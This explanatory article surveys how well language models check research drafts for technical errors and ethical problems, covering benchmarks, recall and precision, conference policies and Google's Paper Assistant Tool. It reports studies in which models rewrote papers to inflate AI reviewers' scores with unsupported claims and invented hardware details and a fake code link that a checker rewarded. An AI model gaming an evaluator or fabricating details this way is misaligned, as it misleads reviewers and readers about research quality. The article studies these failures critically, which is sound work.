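# How reliable language models are for checking the technical soundness and ethics of research

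## What researchers ask a model to check, and how the answers are scored

A large language model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that can read a long document and answer questions about it in ordinary prose. Researchers now use these models to look for faults in their own drafts, proofs and study plans, often before any colleague has read them. A model check is a request to look for such faults, together with the model's report. The simplest form, a single-prompt check, uses one request for the whole document. A multi-stage checker splits the work among several model calls, then combines and filters the results.

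The most direct figures on how many researchers use AI to check papers come from the review of other people's work. NISO's *New Report Highlights Growth in Use of AI by Peer Reviewers* (2026), a notice from an American standards body for publishing and libraries, cites a survey by the publisher Frontiers in which over half of roughly 1,600 researchers had used AI for peer review, compared with 24% in 2024. The evidence on researchers checking their own drafts is less direct. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), the mathematician Tim Gehrunger reports that many colleagues now run a draft through a model before posting it. Gehrunger's team also had a model search posted mathematics papers for counterexamples to their main theorems. It flagged major errors in about 6% of 656 papers from January 2025 to July 2026, but in only 1.5% of 137 papers from the next two months.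 Authors checking their drafts with a model and fixing the errors before posting could explain the drop. But 1.5% of 137 is only two papers, and Gehrunger adds that a model may have more trouble finding errors in arguments that an AI helped to write.

### One request, four tasks

Suppose a psychologist has drafted a paper about an experiment in which 120 students read distressing news stories and then took a memory test. The psychologist uploads the draft to a chatbot and asks for the main technical problems and ethical concerns. The chatbot is probably a general-purpose model. *Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows* (2026) describes a Springer Nature survey of 10,480 researchers in which such models made up 75.9% of all the tools respondents mentioned.

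A few minutes later the psychologist has a report. It starts by summarizing the draft's known weaknesses, mainly that all the students came from one university, which the discussion section already concedes. It then lists ten technical items, including a statistical test whose reported figures are inconsistent with the number of students, and some ethical concerns, such as no description of what the students knew about the stories before they agreed to take part. Each item is labeled "major" or "minor", and the report ends with a reassurance that the main finding holds.

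People who test models give them more specific instructions. Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, asked only for critical problems that would invalidate a paper's conclusions. They told the models to ignore typos and properly acknowledged limitations, and to list up to five problems, each with a location and an explanation. On average, OpenAI's o3 listed 4.8 problems and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro listed 3.3 (both are 2025 models). The length of a report therefore depends partly on the request and the model, so it is a poor guide to how bad the paper is.

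The psychologist's looser request mixes four tasks. The first is to find errors that nobody has noticed yet. The second is to summarise problems that the authors or earlier critics have already acknowledged, and a model can fail at this by distorting a point or leaving it out. The third is to list ethical concerns, which requires judging who might be harmed or wronged. The fourth is to judge how much each item matters, which requires understanding the whole paper and what its field will accept.

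A model can do well at one of these and badly at the next. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes asking ChatGPT 5.6 Sol to check a paper he had published in 2023 with a former student. The model identified a mistake in the proof of one theorem and added that the theorem still seemed to hold. The mistake was real, and the co-author had pointed it out some months earlier. But correctly finding the mistake is not evidence that the model was right about how much it matters, and confirming that the theorem holds takes a repaired proof.

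Larger samples also show that models can find problems but judge their seriousness differently from people. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker on GPT-5 and had people confirm 263 of the mistakes it flagged in published AI papers. The people rated 86 of these as substantive. The checker rated 76 as substantive, but only 62 of those were among the people's 86, so it treated the other 24 as minor. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 review 50 submissions to a machine learning conference. Its reviews raised a good share of the human reviewers' concerns, but it gave the papers an average score of 6.8, while the humans gave 4.3.

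Even within error-finding, a model can do well on one kind of error and badly on another. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) gave models four attempts at each paper. Over those attempts, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated figures. GPT-4.1 found 44.4% of the duplicated figures but under 5% of the errors in equations and proofs.

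### What the model has to work with

The model usually has only the text of the draft, without the data, the analysis code or the researchers' knowledge of what went wrong during testing. If a research assistant entered a column of scores in reverse order, the draft could be consistent and still wrong, and no one could tell from reading it.

Testers remove errors that can't be detected from the paper alone. Zhang and Abernethy worked with withdrawn papers and excluded those in which the fault lay in the code, in unreliable raw data or in a cited work. Son and colleagues excluded errors that a reader could detect only with outside data or code. Published scores therefore cover only errors that are visible in the paper itself. The share of all errors that a check finds can only be lower, and these tests don't measure by how much.

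A model can draw on a good deal of background knowledge when it checks a paper. Bianchi and colleagues' checker flagged a paper's statement that a well-known dataset held 30 million pairs. The true number was about 0.3 million, which the checker must have learned in training because it had no search tool.

Software has to convert a PDF into a form the model can process, and this can damage the text. In pilot runs by Son and colleagues, bad conversions, mostly of formulas, led models to report formatting faults as scientific errors. Zhang and Abernethy found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, another 2025 model, reported no problems in 64.9% of papers supplied as PDFs. When they supplied the papers' typesetting source files instead, the model's rate of finding the error that had led to each paper's withdrawal rose from 11.0% to 24.1%.

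### Why the same request gives different answers

A model writes its answer one word fragment at a time, normally choosing each at random from the likely ones. A small difference early on can lead the rest of its reasoning to focus on a different part of the paper. A setting called temperature controls how random the choices are, but users cannot always lower it. In Zhang and Abernethy's tests, o3 had no temperature setting, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet required a fixed value when reasoning at length.

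Long papers add to the variation. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, point out that checking a hard proof takes more written reasoning than a single call can hold. The model has to spend its effort somewhere, and independent calls may all spend it on the same sections and leave others barely examined. (Their own tool divides the paper into segments for this reason.)

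Son and colleagues ran each model eight times on every paper. A single run of o3 found 18.4% of the listed errors on average, and pooling four runs raised the share to 37.8%. The increase shows that different runs find different errors, so a clean report from one run is weaker evidence of a sound paper than it seems. Switching models also helps. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), a test on psychology papers, found surprisingly little correlation between the errors that different models catch.

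### Recall and precision

Recall and precision describe how well a check finds errors. Recall is the share of the real problems in a document that the check finds. Precision is the share of its warnings that point to real problems.

Suppose the psychologist's draft contains 5 real errors, and 3 of the 10 technical items in the report point to them:

- Recall = real errors found ÷ all real errors in the draft = 3 ÷ 5 = 60%
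- Precision = real errors found ÷ all items listed = 3 ÷ 10 = 30%

The other seven items are false alarms, meaning warnings about things that are not problems. The draft also contains two other errors that the report doesn't mention.

A researcher can work out the precision of a model's report by checking each item in it, but can't calculate recall without a list of the errors the model missed. Castillo-Ramirez had a model check a few dozen published papers. It flagged a mistake in five, and all five mistakes were real. That is perfect precision on a very small sample, and he says he does not know how many mistakes the model missed in the rest. He still thinks the exercise was worthwhile, because he can confirm a concrete objection to a lemma in minutes, while checking all the proofs might take him weeks.

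Asking for more items, or running the check again and pooling the lists, will usually raise recall and lower precision. Jayaram and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which each run lists 10 possible issues and has a 10% chance of catching the one critical error. Ten runs then leave a person with about 100 issues to sift in search of that error. Whether the sifting is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed error would do. It may well be worthwhile for a proof on which a whole paper rests, but hardly for a workshop abstract.

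### Seeded and natural errors

To measure recall, testers need papers whose errors they already know. They get them in two ways.

A seeded error is one that testers deliberately put into a paper. Bianchi and colleagues took five papers that members of their team had co-written, made three copies of each and planted six errors in every copy, 90 in all. The errors ranged from arithmetic slips to faults that only a specialist would recognise. *FLAWS* (2025), another test of error-finding, presents seeding as a solution to noisy data and to the difficulty of assembling test papers on a large scale.

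The weakness of planting errors is that people plant only the ones they can think of. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* the testers drew up 62 categories of error and planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers, but the models found the first set so easily that it was useless as a test. To make harder errors, the testers had to delete text, so that the model needed to notice something missing. Papers with planted errors also do not measure false alarms well, because the original paper may have faults of its own, and a warning about something the testers did not plant may be correct.

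A natural error is one that the authors made themselves and that a correction, withdrawal or retraction later revealed. Such errors are realistic, but few are well documented. Son and colleagues began with withdrawn papers and with comments on PubPeer, a website where readers criticise published work. A first filter left more than 27,000 cases in which a comment pointed to a specific place in a paper. They then kept only recent papers whose errors were visible in the manuscript and admitted by the authors, which left 83 papers with 91 errors.

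A collection like this leaves out every error that nobody noticed or that no author would admit. Its answer key is also incomplete, since a paper withdrawn for one mistake may contain others. A precision figure for natural errors therefore means little unless readers know how warnings outside the key were scored. Son and colleagues counted all such warnings as false alarms, arguing from case studies that they were very unlikely to be right, and o3's precision came out at 6.1%. Zhang and Abernethy had two other model runs judge whether each warning was correct, whether or not it was in the key. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 55.0% of o3's warnings to be true, o3 itself judged 36.9% to be true, and the two agreed that 29.5% were true. The two teams used different papers, so the 6.1% is not strictly comparable, but the other three figures describe the same warnings on the same papers.

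### Why ethics has no answer key

A mathematician can settle whether a lemma fails by working through a case, and the author can then admit the error. Whether the psychologist should have given the students a clearer warning depends on how upsetting the stories were, what the students expected, what local rules require and how valuable the finding is. Careful people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about the answer, as ethicists often do. There is also no collection of real ethical problems comparable to the withdrawn proofs. Journals do retract papers for missing consent or approval, but they usually publish no correction when researchers might have handled a concern better.

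Testers can deliberately introduce a breach of a clear rule into a paper, for instance by deleting the sentence about ethical approval, and count how often a model flags it. When a check requires weighing considerations against each other, they have to compare the model's list of concerns with experts' lists. This measures agreement with the experts, so a model would lose marks for raising a sound concern they had overlooked.

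### What reviewers and ethics committees do

The experts in such comparisons usually do one of two jobs. A journal reviewer is a researcher in the same field whom an editor asks to judge whether a finished manuscript is correct, new and significant, and to recommend a decision. Large computer science conferences work in much the same way. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes one such conference, ICML 2026, which had 17,886 reviewers for 24,661 submissions. The conference expected reviewers to read the whole body of a paper but not necessarily the appendices. A separate group of 56 ethics reviewers looked at submissions that had raised a possible ethical concern.

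Human reviewers also miss errors. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw. Measuring how often a model agrees with reviewers is therefore different from measuring how well it finds a paper's errors.

A research ethics committee does its main work before a study begins. In the United States, the committee for research on people is called an institutional review board, or IRB. Its members read the study plan, consent form and recruitment material, and ask whether the risks to participants are reasonable given the likely benefits, whether people can freely refuse, and who will see their data. They can question the researchers about anything the plan leaves out, demand changes, or withhold permission. A model that reads the psychologist's draft may still point out the missing warning, but it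 is too late to change the study because the students have already read the stories.

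## Three views of what a model check is good for

A check on the study plan might have caught the psychologist's missing warning in time. People who build and study model checks draw different lessons from cases like this. Some urge researchers to check early and often. Others think nobody should rely on a check until someone has measured how well it works. A third group welcomes a model's help in understanding a piece of work but insists that a person judge it, because only a person can be held accountable for the result.

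### Check early and often

Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) is a multi-stage checker for papers in mathematics and computer science. Its developers argue that AI helps people produce papers faster, but a reviewer may still need days to check a dense proof line by line. Jayaram and colleagues count 17,051 submissions to three large AI conferences in 2020 and 45,354 in 2025, and they estimate almost 74,000 for 2026. They conclude that human checking cannot keep up and that AI will have to do part of the work.

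An error is also easiest to fix before submission, when the author can correct it privately. After submission, it takes up reviewers' time, and they may well miss it. Reviewers for the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), for example, rarely check all the proofs in a submission. Once the error is published, other researchers may build on it. The Google team therefore gave PAT's reports only to authors, days to weeks before the deadlines of STOC and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), and some authors reported fixing serious errors in time.

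A comment can be useful even if the author rejects it. Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, in *ICML Experimental Program using Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT)*, advise authors to treat such a comment as a criticism that a reviewer might also make. Working out why it is wrong may show what justification the paper lacks. The organisers of NeurIPS (2026) and ICLR also offer PAT to authors. The ICLR organisers add that, for fairness, all authors should benefit equally from capable models.

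The Google team places this use in a scheme of four roles for AI in peer review, which it compares to the levels of automation in self-driving vehicles.

| Role | What the AI does | Who decides | Main risk, according to the Google team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool for authors | Finds errors and suggests improvements before submission | The authors, who answer for the paper | Weak papers look stronger once the obvious faults are gone |
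| 2. Tool for reviewers | Explains the paper, points out possible flaws and drafts reviews | The reviewer, who answers for the review | Reviewers have to check the AI's criticisms, and may defend false ones to save face |
| 3. Supporting reviewer | Writes its own full review of objective matters such as proofs (in "Role 3.5" it also gives a rating) | A senior human reviewer | False criticisms affect more decisions |
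| 4. Total automation | Runs the whole review | The AI system | The range of opinion narrows |

Using a model to check one's own work belongs to Role 1, where the AI plays no part in deciding whether a conference accepts the paper. Jayaram and colleagues think PAT is ready for Roles 1 and 2, and they expect a gradual shift toward Role 3. A researcher can accept their case for checking drafts without expecting that shift.

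The case for early ethics checks is that researchers get little advice on ethics. *Comparing Human and LLM Ethical Analyses* (Hey, Walsh and Mustafaraj, 2025) looks at computational social science, which studies behaviour through large collections of digital data. Most researchers in the field have little training in ethics and encounter it mainly through their IRB, whose feedback tends to focus on regulatory compliance. The test case was a plan to collect online videos in which children promote beauty products. An IRB had already approved the plan as exempt, but the ethicists and models that examined it for the study both identified further concerns. Hey and colleagues expect models to help most while researchers are still shaping their ideas, and they see no reason to wait before experimenting with them.

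*Chat-IRB* (Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues, 2025) proposes models built for particular ethics committees. Committees often work slowly, judge similar studies differently and lack a searchable record of their past decisions. Incomplete applications add to the delays. A general-purpose model could help with some of these problems, but it may not know the local rules or the concerns of the local population.

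To build a model for its own committee, an institution would first collect past applications, decision letters, minutes, policies and laws. It would then choose an existing model, perhaps one that can run on its own servers to protect confidential material. It would train that model further (fine-tune it), first on research ethics in general and then on the institution's own practice. It would also connect the model to a searchable store of documents, so the model could look up the relevant rule or precedent before answering. Before using the model, staff would compare its recommendations with the committee's past decisions. Once it was in use, they would keep comparing its recommendations with the committee's decisions and use the differences to retrain it.

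Such a model could screen applications, write preliminary reports, compare a proposed decision with earlier ones and answer members' questions during deliberation. Researchers could also use it to screen their own drafts for missing information, possible rule violations and confusing language before submitting them. People would still make the final decision. Porsdam Mann and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on a committee's records may also learn the committee's blind spots, and they call for pilot studies to test the idea.

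### Measure before relying

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, argue that today's AI systems should not produce paper reviews. They are writing about the review of other people's work, but much of their evidence concerns the same kind of report that an author gets from a model check. They say that any automated reviewer must preserve the variety of opinion that several experts supply, and that authors must not be able to raise its scores easily without improving the science.

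To test for variety, the team took all 75,800 reviews of the 19,490 papers under review at ICLR 2026. A detection tool had classed 21% of the reviews as fully AI-generated. The team turned each review into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning and wording, and measured how closely pairs of vectors pointed in the same direction, with 1 meaning exactly the same direction. For reviews of different papers, the average score was 0.486 among the AI-generated reviews and 0.467 among the rest, a small but statistically significant difference.

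The gap was much larger in a controlled test, in which GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two models from late 2025, reviewed 60 of the papers. Reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.882 when models wrote them and 0.811 when people did. For reviews of different papers, the average similarity was 0.646 for GPT-5.1, 0.553 for Claude and 0.470 for people. The models' reviews were more alike partly because they repeated stock questions. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while even the most common phrases in the human reviews appeared for fewer than 1%.

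The models' scores also correlated more strongly with each other (0.49) than with people's scores (0.15). Scores from AI-generated reviews predicted the conference's decisions less accurately than human scores did. Among 8,015 papers with both kinds of review, a randomly chosen accepted paper outscored a randomly chosen rejected one about 82% of the time on human scores and 71% on AI scores.

Baumann and colleagues concede that using only two models and one fixed prompt made the reviews in the controlled test more alike, and that two reviews can use similar language but make different criticisms. Their results are therefore compatible with the finding of *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* that different models catch different errors.

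For the condition about scores, the team tried what it calls paper laundering. It gave a model a paper's source file and an AI review of the paper, and asked for a rewrite that would score higher. The model ran no new experiments and worked without supervision, and each rewrite cost about $0.25. Over 24 combinations of prompts, rewriting models and reviewing models, scores rose by an average of 0.45 on a ten-point scale. The rewritten papers contained more hedging words such as "may" and more emphatic ones such as "robust". The deeper changes mostly added interpretations that the experiments did not support. An author who keeps revising a draft until a model rates it highly could make the same kinds of changes, so a rising score is poor evidence that the research has improved.

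One objection is that human reviewers are unreliable too. In 2021 NeurIPS sent a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Jayaram and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on 23% of these papers, compared with the 35% expected from random acceptance, and suggest from this result that AI might one day do better. Each committee accepted about 23% of the papers, so this level of disagreement means that each rejected about half of what the other accepted. Baumann and colleagues cite the same experiment and accept that human review is this noisy, but argue that human reviewers have different expertise, so their errors partly cancel out, while models trained on similar data are likely to share biases. A trick that works on one human reviewer may not work on the next, but the same rewriting method raised the scores given by all three reviewing models.

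Baumann and colleagues answer three other objections. Some people say that laundering improves papers. Baumann and colleagues agree that AI can make a paper more readable, but they object that laundering tailors it to the AI reviewer's preferences and that no author checks the result. Others expect the problems to disappear as models improve. Baumann and colleagues reply that this does not justify deploying systems that fail today. They also argue that if conferences cannot enforce a ban on AI use, conferences can at least give reviewers well-tested tools.

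They think meeting both conditions would still not be enough for full automation, because a research community would also have to decide who is accountable for a bad review and how much power to hand over. Before any deployment, they want tests of resistance to manipulation, evidence of accuracy with an acceptable rate of false positives, and public information about the models and prompts. They cite false positive rates as high as 35% in current error-finding tools and consider this too high for tools that influence reviewers.

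They accept that such tools may help authors check their own manuscripts. A false alarm there wastes some of the author's time, whereas in a review it can help get someone else's paper rejected. But their demand for measurement still applies when an author wants to treat a clean report as a sign that a draft is sound, because the value of that report depends on the tool's recall, which the author can't see.

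### Keep the judgement with a person

ICML, which offered PAT to authors, also had an unusually explicit rule against reviewers handing judgement to a model. Its 2026 policy did not let some reviewers use language models at all. The others could ask a model to explain concepts, find related work and polish the wording of a review, but the policy barred "delegation of judgement and critique of the paper to LLMs". They could not ask a model for a paper's strengths and weaknesses, the key points of a review or questions for the authors.

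The policy included a sample workflow. The reviewer reads the paper and asks the model about anything unclear, then closes it to write down the summary, strengths, weaknesses and overall verdict. The model comes back only to polish the text. Whatever tools they used, reviewers were fully responsible for everything in their reviews. (Huang, Mairal and colleagues, in *New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027*, have since announced new policies for the next conference.)

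Reviewers were not allowed to ask a model even for a summary. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) explain in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* that this would work against the aim of keeping human assessment central. In a small survey of past reviewers, with 74 replies, about 40% strongly preferred a complete ban for their own reviewing and about 30% strongly preferred the looser policy.

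Some bioethicists make a stronger argument about ethics committees. *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review* (Hosseini, Eisenman and colleagues, 2026), which concerns applications to these committees, argues that people should not outsource the value judgements involved in ethical planning and oversight. A mistake in an application can lead directly to injury or death, and outside readers cannot catch it first because the applications are unpublished. The paper gives the example of Ellen Roche, who died in a Johns Hopkins University trial. Federal investigators attributed her death partly to an inadequate review of what was known about the drug's risks. She died long before language models existed, but Hosseini and colleagues fear that unchecked AI summaries could make such failures more likely.

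They also point out that an application is supposed to show the researchers' own ethical thinking. Journal authors can disclose that they used AI and take responsibility for the text, but disclosure is not enough for an ethics application, because researchers who let a model write it may understand the ethics of their study less well. Resnik, Hosseini and Cobb, who include two of the same authors, ask for less in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, recommending that clinical researchers disclose their use of models and take full responsibility for what they submit.

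Hosseini and colleagues do not think that keeping a "human in the loop" solves the problem. Authors, editors, reviewers and copyeditors have all let through AI-assisted papers that journals later retracted. But they accept that AI could look for overlooked issues after a committee's members finish their own review. The institution would have to validate the tool and run it on its own systems, partly because applications can contain details that identify participants.

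Despite their enthusiasm, Hey and colleagues share part of this worry. They think it is a mistake to credit a model with moral values, and that people who do so may start outsourcing ethical analysis to it, which they call "morally dangerous and undesirable". They want models to support a researcher's thinking, with the investigator keeping final responsibility for a study's ethics.

### Combining early checks with human judgement

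The ICML chairs held both views at once. The same four program chairs introduced the rule for reviewers and signed the announcement offering PAT to authors. PAT gives authors the kind of criticism reviewers could not request.

The two positions are consistent because authors and reviewers have different jobs. The conference relies on a review as the reviewer's own assessment of the paper. An author with a list of possible faults still has to decide which are real and what to do about them, and independent reviewers then judge the paper. ICML hid PAT's comments from reviewers and labeled them "feedback" to avoid suggesting that they were an official review. The announcement warned authors that PAT could flag correct statements or miss real flaws, and made them responsible for verifying its comments.

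In ethics, Hey and colleagues want researchers to consult a model early, while Hosseini and colleagues would bring one into a committee's work only after people had done their own review. A researcher can respect both concerns by listing the ethical problems in a study plan while the plan is still easy to change, before asking a model what is missing.

### Where the views part

Some of the disagreement is about recall and precision. Recall determines how much a report that finds no problems should reassure an author, and precision determines whether going through a long report takes an hour or a week.

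People who agree about technical errors may still disagree about ethics. In SPIRIT's interview *Chat-IRB*, Joel Seah, who co-authored the proposal for committee-specific models, asks whether a committee with little ethical expertise might be justified in deferring somewhat to a model with a strong record. Hosseini and colleagues would still leave the value judgements to people, and a better test score would not settle that disagreement.

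It is also unclear whether finding faults is a form of judgement. The ICML rule treats a request for a paper's weaknesses as delegated judgement. Stanford HAI's *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026) reports that the computer scientist James Zou finds AI very good at spotting gaps but thinks judgement calls still need people. On Zou's view, a researcher can delegate the search for faults and keep the judging, but if the ICML rule is right, this also delegates some of the judging, since a list of weaknesses reflects a view of what matters in a paper.

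Model checks may also affect the people who use them. Hosseini and colleagues fear that researchers and committee members will lose skills they no longer practise. Hey and colleagues consider the danger small for researchers who currently do little ethical thinking, though they call it an empirical question. The answer matters to anyone who defends early checking on the grounds that authors will verify the results, because authors must remain willing and able to do so.

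## The main checking systems and what their users reported

Several computer science conferences have given authors a model's report on their own papers and then asked what they thought of it. An early trial, at the large machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, used GPT-4, which is now several generations old, so its error rate is a poor guide to current tools. But in both that trial and later ones, most authors who replied liked the reports, and many found mistakes in the reports.

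### The NeurIPS 2024 checklist assistant

NeurIPS authors must attach a checklist of 15 questions to each paper. They answer each one "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and justify the answer. Most questions concern technical reporting, such as whether the proofs are complete, whether the results have error bars and whether the paper gives enough detail to repeat the experiments. Several concern ethics. Authors must state whether the work follows the conference's code of ethics, whether they discuss possible harm to society, and whether they have put safeguards on data or models that people could misuse. Two questions apply to research on people. In one, authors give the instructions and pay that participants received. In the other, they report any risks, whether they disclosed those risks and whether an ethics committee approved the research.

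*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that checked these answers before submission. The tool sent GPT-4 a separate request for each question, containing the question, the official guidelines, the author's answer and justification, and the text of the paper with its appendices. The team instructed the model to look for discrepancies between the answer and the paper, suggest specific improvements, and finish with a score of 1 (no issues), 0.5 (minor improvements) or 0 (critical issues). They expected it to be too harsh, so they told it to give zeros sparingly. They also showed authors the two lower scores as a single orange label, "needs improvement". The model did not receive figures or linked code, and it received only the first 15,000 words of longer papers.

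Authors used the assistant 234 times, on 184 different papers. Every submission received "needs improvement" on at least 8 of the 15 questions, and more than half received it on 12 or more, so the label does little to help an author decide what to fix first. The written comments were more specific, usually with four to six points per question, but they included stock advice and were sometimes off topic. For example, the model brought up reproducibility in response to the question about the code of ethics.

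The question about the code of ethics also had the least stable scores. The team ran the assistant several times on the same papers. For the other 14 questions, scores varied significantly less between runs on one paper than between papers. For the code of ethics question, they varied about as much between runs as between papers, so the label an author received may have depended as much on chance as on the paper.

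In the survey, 63 authors answered the same questions before and after using the tool. Afterward, 70% said the suggestions were useful and 70% planned to change their paper or checklist. The share who were positive about the tool's usefulness was about 20 percentage points lower than before they used it. Of the 52 responses that described problems, 20 were about inaccuracy and 14 were about excessive strictness. In one case, the model treated a thought experiment as a real one, and its feedback included a request for details of the set-up. In another, it treated a discussion of "interpretability" as a sign that the study had human participants.

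Most of the changes authors described were modest. In the 35 responses that mentioned any, authors promised fuller justifications on the checklist in 14 and more detail about experiments, datasets or computing in 6. They planned to correct a wrong answer in only 2. Authors resubmitted 40 of the papers, 39 of them with at least one rewritten justification. More than half of the rewritten justifications were at least twice as long as before. Scores rose on 13% of the questions with a new justification, but also on 7% of the questions where the author had changed neither the answer nor the justification, so part of the improvement may be noise.

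Goldberg and colleagues then tested whether someone could raise the scores without improving the paper. They had another model, GPT-4o, rewrite the justifications in response to the assistant's feedback, with three attempts per paper. Average scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. Some of the new justifications were invented, including a description of hardware that appeared nowhere in the paper and a placeholder link to a nonexistent code repository. The assistant gave these full marks, although each request included the paper's text and the model could have checked it for the hardware. An honest author could get a similar result by asking a chatbot to "improve" the checklist and not reading the new answers closely.

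A second checklist tool from the same year, *ACL Ready* (Galarnyk, Routu and colleagues, 2024), went further and drafted the answers itself. It covers the responsible-research checklist that language technology conferences use. Of 13 student evaluators, 92% found it useful and easy to use, but each had tried it on a randomly chosen published paper. The team did not measure the accuracy of the answers because the text the tool read often differed from the published version. They want authors to treat the drafts as a prompt for reflection and to check each one, but an author in a hurry could export them unchecked, which would defeat the purpose of the checklist.

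### How Google's Paper Assistant Tool works

Google's PAT examines the paper itself. It divides the work among several agents, which here means model calls with different jobs. Jayaram and colleagues describe four steps:

1. A "segmenter" agent divides the paper into sets of pages that share a theme, such as theory or experiments. The sets can overlap and their pages need not be consecutive, so a theorem can stay together with a proof in the appendix.
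2. The segmenter gives each segment a computing budget that depends on how dense and complex it is. A difficult proof gets more than an easy introduction.
3. Review agents check the segments in depth. Each concentrates on its own segment but has the full paper as context, so it can look up a definition or an assumption from elsewhere.
4. A synthesis agent combines the reports and removes duplicates. It also runs Google searches to catch inventions, such as a theorem or a cited paper that does not exist.

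In the pilot at the theory conference STOC, the Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) gave authors a summary of their paper's contributions, a list of possible mistakes and improvements, and a list of minor corrections. Cohen-Addad and Woodruff (2025) say in *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* that the list of possible mistakes and improvements often went through individual lemmas and theorems. That version looked only for mathematical errors. For ICML, the team extended PAT to experiments, so it could point out confounding factors and missing comparisons. Both versions used Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a 2025 model that explores several lines of reasoning at once and combines them.

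### The arithmetic of repeated runs

An author without access to PAT could run an ordinary single-prompt check many times and pool the warnings. Jayaram and colleagues argue against this with a hypothetical case in which each run produces 10 warnings and has a 10% chance of a critical find. Ten runs would then produce 100 warnings and, on average, one critical find.

That average hides a good chance of finding nothing. If the runs are independent:

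- Chance that all ten runs miss the error = 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%
- Chance that at least one run finds it = 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

So the author could check all 100 warnings and still have a one-in-three chance of submitting the paper with the error in it. A 95% chance of finding the error would take 29 runs, which would produce about 290 warnings.

Jayaram and colleagues' figures only weakly support their claim that repetition badly lowers precision. One run has a 10% chance of giving one useful warning among 10, so on average 1% of its warnings are useful. Ten runs have a 65% chance of catching the error at least once among 100 warnings, which gives 0.65%. Most of the extra burden is the work of sifting through the warnings. Precision would fall further if each run repeated the same true warnings but produced new false ones. If the false alarms also recurred, merging duplicates would shorten the list considerably.

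Real runs are not independent in the way this calculation assumes. In the tests by Son and colleagues, o3 found 18.4% of the errors in one run and 37.8% in four. If every error had been equally likely to be found in each run, four runs would have found about 56%. Some errors were evidently much easier to find than others, and o3 kept finding the easy ones. This fits the Google team's other objection to repetition, that separate runs may all concentrate on the same parts of a paper.

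PAT's design is meant to address both problems. The segmenter makes sure that an agent examines each part, and the synthesis agent shortens the list. PAT found 89.7% of known errors in retracted papers, against 55.2% for a single request to the same model. But the team did not compare PAT with ten pooled runs, so the result does not show whether PAT finds more errors than repeated requests using the same amount of computing. The team also did not report PAT's precision on those papers. The closest substitute is what authors said about the accuracy of the reports they received.

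### What authors said about PAT

The STOC pilot ran in November 2025. According to Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, authors opted in with more than 80% of the papers submitted by the time it ended. The ICML pilot ran in January 2026 and covered about 4,500 papers. The organisers first limited it to people who had published at one of five machine learning conferences, but soon opened it to almost anyone with an account on the submission site. Authors waited about 30 minutes on average for a report.

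The ICML results appear in the paper by Jayaram and colleagues and in a blog post by Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*.

| Authors' answer | STOC, from the paper (124 respondents) | ICML, from the paper (733 respondents) | ICML, from the blog (869 responses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would use PAT again | 97% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| Feedback very or mostly helpful | 92.7% | 90.7% | 73.3% |
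| Improved clarity or readability | 85.1% | 87.0% | 87.3% |
| Has educational value | 75.2% | 83.9% | 84.5% |
| Feedback mostly or all grounded (factual) | 55.8% | 64.8% | Not given |
| Found theory gaps that took over an hour to fix | 11.6% | 35.4% | 35.4% |
| Led to new experiments | Not given | 31% | 31% |

The last two rows are the most informative because they cover what authors did, not only how they felt. Some repairs were large. One author reported "an embarrassingly simple bug that evaded us for months", and fixing it meant changing or adding seven or eight pages of technical content. The computer scientist Vijay Vazirani wrote that PAT had found a subtle but fatal bug in an algorithm, in time to fix it. A third author needed two hours to write down an easy fix.

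The paper says that PAT found significant theory errors in more than one in three ICML respondents' papers, but the blog post specifies that this figure, 35.4%, covers only respondents whose papers contained theory. The 31% covers only those whose papers contained experiments. The 11.6% at STOC is about 14 of 124 people.

Jayaram and colleagues suggest that the ICML figure is higher because ICML is not a theory conference and its papers may be less rigorous. That is plausible, but the two groups used different versions of PAT, which could also explain the difference.

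The figures for grounding look much weaker. More than four in ten STOC respondents, and about a third of those at ICML, did not describe the feedback as mostly or entirely factual. When Jayaram and colleagues announced the ICML program, they said PAT would act as a "high-precision filter". In their paper, they still treat the result as strongly positive, given how often language models make things up. Authors most often reported mistakes about dates and recent events, trouble reading PDFs, and false claims that a correct argument was wrong. The team says it has addressed the first two. The third is the most burdensome for a mathematician, who may have to work through a correct proof again to confirm it.

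Most STOC respondents still called the feedback helpful. Cohen-Addad and Woodruff explain that the respondents were experts who filtered out the noise and used the rest as a starting point for their own checks. That explanation fits poorly with the large share of respondents who saw educational value in the tool, since students are less able to tell a false objection from a real one.

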